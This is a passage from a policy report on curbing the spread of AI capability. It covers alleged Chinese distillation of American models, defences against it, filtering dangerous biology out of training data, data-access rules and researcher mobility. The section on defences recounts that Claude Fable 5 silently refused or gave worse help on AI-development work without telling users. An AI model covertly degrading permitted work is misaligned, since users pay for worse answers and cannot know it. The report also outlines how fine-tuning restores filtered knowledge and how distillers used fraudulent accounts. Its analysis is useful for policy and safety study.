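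The company still needs its own or rented chips to train the student model. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because a company short of chips can train and distil less. That's a fair point, but distillation also makes each chip that a Chinese company does obtain more useful.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers without permission. In June the company accused Alibaba of a larger campaign of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

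| Company | Exchanges | Skills it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and replies on political topics that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |

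MiniMax made about four-fifths of the exchanges in the February total. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had made a similar complaint in a memo to the House Select Committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models (Taipei Times, 2026). According to passages of the memo quoted in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically. Google also reported attempts to extract skills from its Gemini models.

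*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, published by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, adds StepFun and Z.ai to the list of companies and alleges that they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June accusation. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry responded to the September advisory by calling the claims groundless and saying that distillation is a common practice that American companies also use. In private talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment.

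The exchange counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. A report by the American think tank SCSP, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, warns that nobody has independently verified them. There is better evidence that distillation is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found researchers openly describing how they trained Chinese models on American ones. But most of those projects involved smaller models, and distillation is not illegal in itself.

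### Is 16 million exchanges a lot?

Anthropic did not publish the length of the exchanges. At 3,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges come to 48 billion tokens. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, which is plausible for coding agents that work through long tasks.

| | 3,000 tokens per exchange | 25,000 tokens per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 48 billion | 400 billion |
| Share of a 15-trillion-token training set | 0.3% | 2.7% |
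| Compared with Olmo 3's fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens | 2.4 times | 20 times |

The comparison with Olmo 3 is more useful. In the first stage of training, a model reads trillions of tokens of ordinary text, and 48 billion more would make little difference. Developers use distilled answers later, when they fine-tune the model on examples of good work. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* puts a typical set for this stage at around a million prompts. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have filled several such sets, while DeepSeek's 150,000 were too few for one, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

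A few good examples can also make the next stage, reinforcement learning, work better. The student learns from its own successful attempts, so it learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Suppose it solves a type of problem once in 1,000 tries and gets 16 tries at each problem. It will succeed at least once on only 1.6% of the problems. If a teacher's examples raise its success rate to 5% per try, it will succeed at least once on 56% of them, and reinforcement learning can then raise the rate further. Lambert thinks this help is greatest when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead.

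After that the teacher matters much less, because reinforcement learning uses the student's own attempts, and producing them takes most of the computing. Beren thinks the teacher's examples are helpful but unnecessary at any stage, since a developer can instead have the student make many attempts and train it on the best ones.

### What experiments show

DeepSeek tested distillation by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model. The Qwen model solved 72.6% of the problems from a hard mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. A Qwen model of the same size solved only 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples.

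This is strong evidence that distillation works for a small student, but weaker evidence about companies trying to match the best models. Those companies need large students, and large models benefit more from reinforcement learning. R1-Zero, which is much larger than the small student and had no teacher, did almost as well as R1 on the same contest. DeepSeek also had R1's complete reasoning to train on, which buyers of closed models are not supposed to see. Lambert thinks answers without the reasoning would be very hard to learn from.

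Student models can also pick up a teacher's style without its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters often liked the student models' answers as much as ChatGPT's, but the students barely improved at tasks the collected answers did not cover. This may help explain why MiniMax and Moonshot reportedly asked for so much material on particular skills.

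The strongest model is not always the best teacher, either. Lambert reports that the teams that built Olmo and OpenThoughts, an open collection of reasoning examples, struggled to improve their students by switching to stronger teachers. A smaller model they hadn't expected to do well often worked better, and some teachers made the student worse.

### Does distillation explain Chinese progress?

The September advisory describes distillation as the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Anthropic claims only that Chinese progress depends on it "in significant part". Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

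Two claims in the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 among the teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, seven months before GPT-5 came out. The agencies may have meant later updates to those models. They also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 appeared too late to have affected Kimi K3. MiniMax's quick switch shows that a company can start collecting answers within a day, but filtering them and training on them takes longer. The agencies may have evidence they did not publish.

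The timing of Chinese progress does not settle the question. On the Epoch AI index charted by SCSP, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023 and by 3 points in January 2025. Most of that narrowing came before the big campaigns attributed to Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba, which Anthropic and the agencies date from mid-2025. By November 2025 the gap had grown to about 9 points. But Chinese companies may have distilled American models earlier without anyone counting, and the gap might have grown more without the later campaigns.

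If answers from Claude were the main cause of the rivals' gains, those that collected the most should have gained the most. Moonshot had about a quarter as many recorded exchanges as MiniMax, yet it went on to make the leading open model. This test is rough because Anthropic counted only the exchanges it detected, and Moonshot could have learned from other American models.

A better test began in the autumn of 2026, when American companies made distillation harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One unnamed source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new limits on rented chips could push the release into 2027. On this account, the safeguards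 contributed to a delay of about a month, and the chip rule may add a longer one. Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime.

The delay is too recent and too thinly sourced to prove much. If Chinese developers fall steadily further behind over the next year, it will be hard to tell how much is due to the safeguards and how much to the chip rule. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a "temporary setback", mostly for independent developers like Moonshot, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. Beren expects Chinese companies to hire Chinese experts to write training material instead.

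The sceptics have interests too. Lambert builds open models, and Beren's employer, Zyphra, distils other companies' models. Even so, their account fits the evidence better than the agencies' does. Distillation seems to save a developer time and money on particular skills, but the developer still needs a good model of its own, a lot of computing power and people who can run reinforcement learning. The White House conceded part of this in its April memorandum on distillation, quoted by Asia Times, which says that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

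### Defences and honest users

Sellers can check who their customers are. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups because distillers most often posed as these. Real students and start-ups now have more to prove before they get access. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described this as a general trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to use.

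Companies can also look for suspicious patterns of use, but an honest AI researcher's use may look similar. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard for work on building AI models. According to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, Fable 5 refused some requests and gave worse help with others, including training competing models and debugging AI code, without telling the user. Researchers therefore paid for worse answers without knowing it. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, but told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms while it improved the system.

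Hiding a model's reasoning keeps the most useful training material from rivals, but it also prevents users from checking how the model reached an answer. Google and OpenAI hide their models' reasoning, and Anthropic encrypts Claude's. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further restriction on how customers may edit conversations that contain encrypted reasoning. The restriction applies to every customer on the newest models and to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on several others. Many developers edit conversations for ordinary reasons, such as shortening them, and their software may now produce errors until they rewrite it. They can drop the hidden reasoning instead, but the model may then use many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

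Another approach is to make the answers harder to learn from. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to change how a teacher model picks its tokens so that student models trained on its reasoning learn less. The stronger the protection, the less accurate the teacher's answers became. The September advisory recommends altering answers only for suspected distillers, which spares most customers but gives anyone wrongly suspected a worse product, possibly without their knowledge.

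Sellers could protect themselves better by sharing information about fraudulent accounts. They do some of this through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but fear that sharing more could break antitrust law, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. If they shared more, a customer wrongly flagged by one company could have trouble with all of them.

If Claude becomes too difficult to use as a teacher, a developer can still switch to another closed model or to an open one, which is only a few months behind. Lambert suspects open models may be easier to learn from, because developers can modify them. An open model also reveals its probabilities, so the original method works on it. The only complete defence for a closed model is to stop selling direct access, and Lambert does not expect any leading company to give up that business.

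### What Washington has done

On 23 April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on what it called industrial-scale distillation. In it, the government promises to share information with American AI companies, to help them coordinate and to develop best practices. On punishment, the government commits only to "explore a range of measures". The memorandum creates no new duties for companies or customers.

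A bill in Congress, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), would do more. It would require the government to publish a list of the companies responsible and consider putting them on the Entity List, and would let the president freeze their assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously, according to Center for Data Innovation (2026), which wants changes so that the bill doesn't discourage legitimate research. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still calling on Congress to pass it. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) reports that a second bill, from October, would have the American standards agency write guidance on the problem.

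As of mid-October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Listing a company might not achieve much. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 over its links to the Chinese military, and has since released some of the best open models. Freezing a company's assets would hurt it more, but would also affect American firms. Cloud providers would have to screen their customers more carefully, and firms that have built products on Chinese open models could face legal trouble.

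Klaassen (2026) argues in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* that the US government's positions on AI training are inconsistent. On 1 September the Justice Department argued in court that AI companies may train on copyrighted text without permission. About a week later, other agencies condemned Chinese companies for training on the answers of American models. The Chinese companies allegedly used false accounts and broke terms they had accepted, but that objection to fraud would not apply to a company that learned the same skills from a published model. Just Security describes research suggesting that this already happens in China, where skills taken from American models spread between developers through open releases. Sanctions on the first company to take them would come too late to stop that spread.

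## Do limits on training data hold?

Much of a model's knowledge comes from text, images and measurements that people made. Some developers and biologists want to keep dangerous knowledge out of models. Authors and website owners want AI companies to pay for their work or stop using it. The American government wants to keep its citizens' health, location and financial records from China and other rival states. The available substitutes differ for each aim. A developer who can't use one novel for training can usually use another, but a spy who wants to know where an American soldier lives can't find out from another country's records.

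### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

A developer can remove documents from the training data so that the model never learns what is in them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on biology related to weapons, using fairly harmless knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous kind.

The filtering software first flagged every document with at least two words from a list of suspicious terms, about 8% of the main training set. The strict filter removed everything flagged. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the documents flagged in the data for the last stage of training and cleared nearly half of them. The review used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

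O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did no better than chance on a test that did not let them compare the possible answers, but they did about as well as an unfiltered model on questions about other subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text on those subjects, in about 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. The best of these is circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous topics.

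| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Works | Works |
| After fine-tuning on unrelated text | Still works | Soon fails |
| After fine-tuning on the dangerous subject | Mostly works | Fails much sooner |
| With the answer in the prompt | Fails | Mostly works |
| After fine-tuning on the subject, with the answer in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

Filtering therefore partly succeeded. It kept the knowledge out of the model, but the model could still use a passage given in its prompt. A model with a search engine could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues answer that a person could use the search engine too, so the model would add little. That argument is fair for this test, which required only facts stated in the passage. But a stronger model might also explain the passage or help someone apply it.

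The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Anyone who can do that can easily train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get, and might take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of experts' time. If so, the data could be a bottleneck for a small group even though the computing is almost free, while a government could pay for both.

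These were small models, weaker than others of their size, and the tests were multiple-choice. A filter also affects only the models of the developer that uses it, and a user can download another developer's unfiltered model. When *Deep Ignorance* came out, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had said precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate.

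### Graded access to biological data

Some developers of models trained on genetic sequences have also withheld data on certain pathogens from training. This safeguard matters more for these models because, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out, they cannot refuse a request.

Withholding such data from everyone would hurt medical research, so several proposals would give different people different access. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke (2026) sort pathogen data into five levels by how much each type would add to a model's dangerous abilities. They also propose rules for newly created data, which is the easiest kind to control because nobody has copied it yet. Data that has been in public archives for years is already on many computers.

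*BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological questions, includes a similar plan. Developers would remove the most sensitive material from training data, and their models would refuse to discuss it with almost everyone. Verified scientists supervised by their institutions could access a middle category of material, and everything else would stay open. But nobody has yet deployed the necessary identity checks systematically for AI and biology.

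O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could do this by filtering the training data, then letting trusted users connect the model to a database of the removed material. The model's ability to use whatever is in its prompt would then be useful. In an open model that ability is a weakness, because a developer that publishes the weights cannot control who connects the model to which data.

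### Websites and copies elsewhere

A website's owner can ask AI companies not to collect its pages. The request usually goes in a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers (page-collecting programs) that should stay away. The file does not block crawlers, although European copyright law gives some opt-outs legal force. Even if every crawler complies with the file, copies of the text may remain in old archives, on other sites that quote it and in search results.

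Reddit has a deal that gives Google access to its posts. In October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity, an AI search company, and SerpApi, which sends Google automated searches disguised as searches by ordinary users and sells the results. Reddit alleges that Perplexity got Reddit posts this way without paying Reddit. A federal judge in Manhattan largely refused to throw out the case, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reported the decision in early August. The ruling lets Reddit try to prove its claims but does not settle whether they are right.

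Google has done worse against the same company, SerpApi. It sued under the American law against breaking digital locks, which Reddit also uses. *Court tosses Google's DMCA suit against scraper SerpApi* (Stan, 2026) reports that a judge in California dismissed the suit in July 2026, ruling that search results are public facts. *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that the July ruling ended the claim over ordinary results for good, and that the judge dismissed the rest on 9 November.

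In *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, Masnick (2026) thinks Reddit's case is weak too, because Reddit's users hold the copyright in their posts, SerpApi collected the posts from Google rather than Reddit, and neither defendant was a party to Reddit's deal with Google. He also worries that such suits make everyone, not just AI companies, pay for access to the open web.

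If Reddit loses, a website that wants to appear in Google's results may have no good way to keep its text from AI companies. If Reddit wins, collecting text through Google will be riskier, but customers could move to another collector. SerpApi has about 42 employees and a few million dollars in revenue, so a replacement would not need to be large.

### The price of pirated books

Authors have won far more money than websites have. On 20 July 2026 a judge approved a settlement in which Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for using pirated books to train Claude. The Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per book. Authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered.

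The settlement penalizes Anthropic for how it got the books, not for training on them. An earlier judge in the case, William Alsup, had ruled that training on copyrighted books was legal but downloading them from pirate websites was not. He had also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books and scan them. At an assumed $30 each, one copy of each of the 482,000 books would cost about $14.5 million, a hundredth of the settlement, though scanning would add to that and some books are hard to find. The case therefore gives companies a strong reason to buy books instead of pirating them, but it does not let authors keep their books out of a model.

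Each owner has little bargaining power because other text can usually replace theirs. If we also assume 130,000 tokens per book, all the books in the settlement come to about 63 billion tokens, or 0.4% of a 15-trillion-token training set. Books are better than most web text, so they probably matter more than their share of the tokens suggests, but a developer could lose any one of them without noticing. The authors got so much because they sued as a group, and owners, like countries imposing sanctions, have more power when they act together.

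### When models write the text

A developer can also have a model write training text, called synthetic data. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. A model can restate facts from a book or article in new words, which gives the developer much of the content without the original text.

Synthetic text is less useful where nobody can check it easily. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained successive models on earlier models' output and found that rare information disappeared and quality fell. Other researchers have avoided most of this damage by keeping the human text and adding synthetic text to it. A developer therefore needs a stock of human text, but not necessarily a new one for each model.

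It can also be difficult to produce a particular effect with synthetic text. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite their biology documents with false information, hoping to further reduce the filtered models' knowledge. Training on the false versions often raised the models' test scores instead. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough about the subject from the text to guess better.

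A model also cannot supply facts it has no access to, such as tomorrow's news or an experimental result that nobody has measured. It can, however, paraphrase a newspaper's archive, so a website with a steady supply of new posts has more to sell than the owner of an old archive. This helps explain why AI companies sign licensing deals.

### Keeping American data from rival states

In January 2025 the Justice Department issued a rule to stop "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) from buying sensitive data about Americans. The rule also covers foreign companies at least half owned by those countries or by companies based there. For most data, it applies only above a quantity that depends on how sensitive the data is.

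| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric data, such as images of faces | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Certain identifiers, such as social security numbers | 100,000 people |

The limits apply to any amount of data linked to government employees or sensitive government sites. They still apply if the seller removes names or encrypts the records, but not if the data is already lawfully public.

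Data brokers, which collect and sell personal records, may not sell this data to buyers from the six countries. Nobody may give such buyers bulk genomic data. Companies may still hire suppliers or staff linked to these countries, or accept certain investments from them, if they follow security requirements meant to prevent access to the data.

To prevent resale, the rule also requires an American broker that sells to any other foreign buyer to make the buyer promise by contract not to resell the data to one of the six countries. A broker that learns of or suspects a breach must report it within 14 days. CustomsMobile's *Other prohibited data-brokerage transactions involving potential onward transfer to countries of concern* reproduces an example from the rule's text in which an American app breaks the law by passing its users' locations to a European advertising exchange without obtaining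 this promise.

This depends heavily on the buyer's honesty, because a company that resells data keeps its own copy and an inspector would find nothing missing.

Buyers might also get around the limit by splitting a purchase among several sellers. A company adds up its sales to the same buyer over 12 months to see whether they pass the limit (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026, *Act before the notice arrives*). A Chinese buyer might therefore get 5,000 genomes by buying 100 from each of 50 sellers. The rule forbids deals designed to evade it, but each seller would see only a small sale. A rival state could also set up a company inside the United States, since the main definition covers foreign companies. The Justice Department can add such a company to its list, but it first has to discover who is behind it.

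### What enforcement has shown

The rule took effect on 8 April 2025. For the first three months, the Justice Department did not prioritize civil enforcement against companies that were trying to comply, according to Orrick's *DOJ begins enforcement of its Data Security Program* (2025). The last requirements took effect that October. A company that breaks the rule can face a civil penalty of $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

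Anderson and colleagues, who advise companies on the rule, call its enforcement "active" but name no case in which the government has imposed a penalty. The lawsuits they describe come from private citizens. The rule does not let people sue over violations, so the plaintiffs sue under a wiretapping law and cite the rule to show that a company intercepted their data for an unlawful purpose.

In June 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let one of these suits go ahead. The suit, described in Law360's *Ad Seller Can't Shake Wiretap Suit Over Temu Data Transfers*, accuses an advertising technology company of sending Americans' data to Temu, a Chinese online shop. The judge found it plausible that this broke the Justice Department's rule. Law360's *Google Data Sharing With Temu Violates DOJ Rule, Suit Says* describes a similar accusation against Google. No court has ruled that either company broke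 the rule, but if the accusations are true, a Chinese company could use ordinary advertising to get much of the data it can no longer buy from a broker.

Nobody has published how much data the rule has stopped, so its displacement rate is unknown. Rival states can also steal data. In 2020 American prosecutors charged four Chinese military officers with hacking the credit agency Equifax and taking the records of about 145 million Americans. A ban on sales does nothing about records that a rival state already has. Some records, such as genomes, stay useful for a lifetime, but others lose value quickly. A phone's location from 2024 is a poor guide to where its owner is now, so a spy needs a continuing supply of location data.

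The rule also hinders spying more than AI development. A Chinese company that wants to train a model to read medical scans can use scans of Chinese patients, but a spy agency that wants to blackmail an American official needs that official's records.

### When data is a bottleneck

Data is most likely to be a bottleneck when it is rare, expensive to produce and held by few people. Ordinary web text is none of these, so a developer that loses one source can use many others. Specialised experimental data can be all three, and replacing withheld laboratory measurements may require a laboratory, materials, trained staff and months of work, because more computing cannot supply the missing results.

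Bloomfield and colleagues therefore argue that data controls may be among the most effective ways to limit dangerous biological models, now that computing and programming help are widely available. The argument is strongest for unpublished data and for groups that cannot run their own experiments. A state with good laboratories could repeat the experiments, so the controls would only delay it.

Such data is also hard to keep scarce. Scientists normally share results so that others can check them, and many journals and funders require sharing. Published data, like published model weights, cannot be recalled, so its holders have to decide who may see it before they publish.

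## What happens when researchers cannot be hired or cannot move?

A published result rarely contains everything another laboratory needs to repeat it. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser. They had detailed articles, but none succeeded without help from someone who had already built one. Scholars call such unwritten know-how tacit knowledge.

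A restriction on people can withhold either labour or know-how. A company that cannot get a visa for a programmer loses labour, and it can usually hire another programmer somewhere else. A chip plant that loses the only engineer who knows why a machine keeps spoiling wafers may have nobody else to ask. Its staff then have to find the cause by trial and error, which is slow because a wafer takes months to pass through the plant.

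Know-how stays once somebody has taught it. If an engineer trains ten colleagues and then returns to his own country, the plant loses one worker but keeps most of what he knew. So a limit on the spread of know-how has to start before the teaching, while a limit on labour can start at any time.

### Jobs that moved when workers could not

The best measurements concern the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled foreign workers. In 2004 the yearly cap on new visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000. Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, linked visa records to data on American multinationals and their foreign affiliates, and compared companies that had relied heavily on H-1B workers with companies that had not. After the cap fell, employment at foreign affiliates grew 27% more for the companies that had relied heavily on the visa, according to NBER's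 *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020). Much of the growth was in China, India and Canada.

Glennon also estimated that the companies best placed to move work abroad hired 0.9 people there for every visa the government rejected. If each new employee did the job the rejected worker would have done, the displacement rate for these companies was about 0.9. The figure does not apply to a small firm with no foreign office, which may leave the job empty. But multinationals do about 80% of American companies' domestic research and development, so they matter most here.

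This is a poor result for a government that wanted companies to hire Americans instead. Some of the skilled work even went to China, which American chip rules now target.

Glennon published the final version in 2024, but the policy change it studies is more than twenty years old and affected skilled workers in general. Companies can probably move AI research more easily than most work, since researchers already use distant chips over the internet. But a developer with secrets to protect may not want to open offices in several countries.

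A newer restriction is the $100,000 fee that President Trump imposed in September 2025 on new H-1B workers coming from abroad. *Trump wants a $103,265 fee on new H-1B visas* (Stan, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled against the fee in June 2026 and that the government proposed a permanent fee of $103,265 in August. By late September the government had also renewed the blocked fee, according to *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026).

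Over a three-year stay, the proposed fee comes to about $34,000 a year. That is about a third of a $100,000 salary but only 3% of a $1 million salary, so a leading AI company can pay it for a star researcher more easily than a start-up can pay it for an ordinary engineer. Companies could also avoid the original fee by hiring foreign students already in the United States, because it did not apply to students who changed to an H-1B there.

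Osmonbekov (2026), in *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas*, cites a Wharton economist who expects the fee to push jobs overseas, as Glennon's results would suggest. Bhattacharya (2026), in *US is losing immigrant tech talent due to H-1B visa uncertainty*, describes tech workers moving to countries with well-paid jobs and steadier immigration laws. These predictions and individual stories don't show how many AI researchers the fee has kept out, and the court cases will make its effect hard to measure.

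### Americans in Chinese chip plants

The American chip controls of October 2022 restricted people as well as machines. They required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping Chinese plants make advanced chips. The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 senior executives with American citizenship at 16 listed Chinese chip companies.

The first effects came within days. American equipment makers pulled their engineers out of YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, and the Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. YMTC reportedly asked Americans in its core technical jobs to leave.

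Nobody has published a count of who took over their work. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese equipment maker AMEC after a career in Silicon Valley, kept his job by changing his nationality. He took back Chinese citizenship, according to the company's annual report for 2024. The rule restricts Americans, so it stopped covering his know-how once he was no longer American.

The delay is also hard to measure. In December 2022 the research firm TrendForce thought YMTC might have to leave the market for advanced flash memory by 2024. But in 2023 the analysis firm TechInsights found a YMTC chip on sale with 232 layers of memory cells, among the most advanced in the world. YMTC might have expanded faster if it had kept its American staff, but it lost access to American machines at the same time, and nobody can separate the effects of the two losses.

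People of other nationalities can also supply the know-how. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype of the most advanced type of lithography machine. Some had worked under false names, and recruits could get signing bonuses of several hundred thousand dollars. The prototype produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

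ASML needed nearly two decades to turn its first prototype into a commercial product. If the Chinese team does the same in five years, the engineers it hired will have saved it a lot of time. But a chip plant also needs precise mirrors and other parts that few companies can make, and the team cannot get those by hiring people.

### Covert recruitment in Taiwan

Taiwan has more to lose than most places when chip engineers leave, because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips there. Losing even one engineer can matter a great deal. Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, became co-chief executive of its Chinese rival SMIC in 2017. Two years later, SMIC was mass-producing chips a generation more advanced than before.

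Chinese companies need official permission to do business in Taiwan, including hiring. In March 2025 Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said it was investigating 11 Chinese companies for recruiting engineers illegally. It alleged that SMIC had opened an office in Taiwan through a company registered in Samoa to hide the office's Chinese ties. In January 2026 prosecutors charged two Taiwanese citizens with helping the Chinese phone maker OnePlus hire more than 70 engineers, and sought the arrest of its chief executive, Pete Lau.

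These offices let a Chinese company use Taiwanese engineers without asking them to move. But Taiwan's police can search an office in Taipei, which they could not do in Shanghai. Closing the office ends the supply of labour, but colleagues in China keep whatever the engineers have already explained to them, and an engineer who liked the work can still take a job in China.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

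If Chinese AI companies depended on American universities, Washington could slow them down by refusing visas to Chinese students. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) tested part of this idea by tracing the careers of the people named on DeepSeek's first five papers. They used OpenAlex, a database that records the institutions researchers list on their publications. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update covering two more papers.

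| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At least one American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

In the first study, 31 of the 49 authors with American ties had spent only a year in the United States. A ban on Chinese students would therefore not have affected most of DeepSeek's staff.

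Losing the researchers with American ties might still have hurt DeepSeek, because they averaged about twice as many citations as the whole group. DeepSeek's core team also looks more international than the rest. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten had purely Chinese careers, according to the update.

However, the database is a weak source for individual careers. Its list of American employers includes Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Pfizer, which are unlikely employers of language-model researchers. It also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving between China and the United States, although published accounts place his studies and career in China. OpenAlex has most likely merged different people with the same name. This would add foreign institutions to some careers, so the true share of purely Chinese careers may be higher than the table suggests.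 The true share could also be lower, because the database would miss time abroad for a student who published nothing there.

Zegart and Johnston also conclude that the United States trains researchers who then leave. In the update, 70% of the authors who had worked in more than one country ended up in China. But a study of DeepSeek's authors covers mostly people who work for DeepSeek, and leaves out Chinese graduates who stayed in America and joined OpenAI or Google. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 90% of all Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015 were still in the United States in 2017.

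At that rate, if the United States turned away 100 doctoral students, it would lose 90 researchers to deny China ten with American training. Many of the 100 would then study and work in China. The rate may have fallen since, as Chinese AI companies have become better places to work, but only a large drop would reverse the argument. Zegart and Johnston do not recommend keeping students out either. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI’s Talent Base* (2025) calls for the United States to compete harder to attract and keep foreign researchers.

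### Beijing's travel limits

China worries about losing the same people, and since early 2026 leading AI researchers at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to go abroad. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026) relays a September Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval too, even for short trips. The family requirement is not a complete ban, and it is unclear how many families it covers.

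A broader rule that took effect on 15 September lets officials stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken technology export rules and may endanger the country's "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that officials could define such terms vaguely and adjust them easily (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

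Keeping someone's family at home makes it much harder for them to leave for good, but it doesn't stop a graduate student who is not yet important enough to need approval. Bloomberg's report, as summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), suggests that ambitious specialists may now decide to go abroad early in their careers. In that case, the limits would retain current experts but lose some future ones.

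Chinese developers also publish a lot of what their researchers know. Anyone can read DeepSeek's papers and download its weights, whether or not its researchers can travel abroad. The travel limits mainly protect what the papers leave out, such as which experiments failed.

### Manus moves to Singapore and partly back

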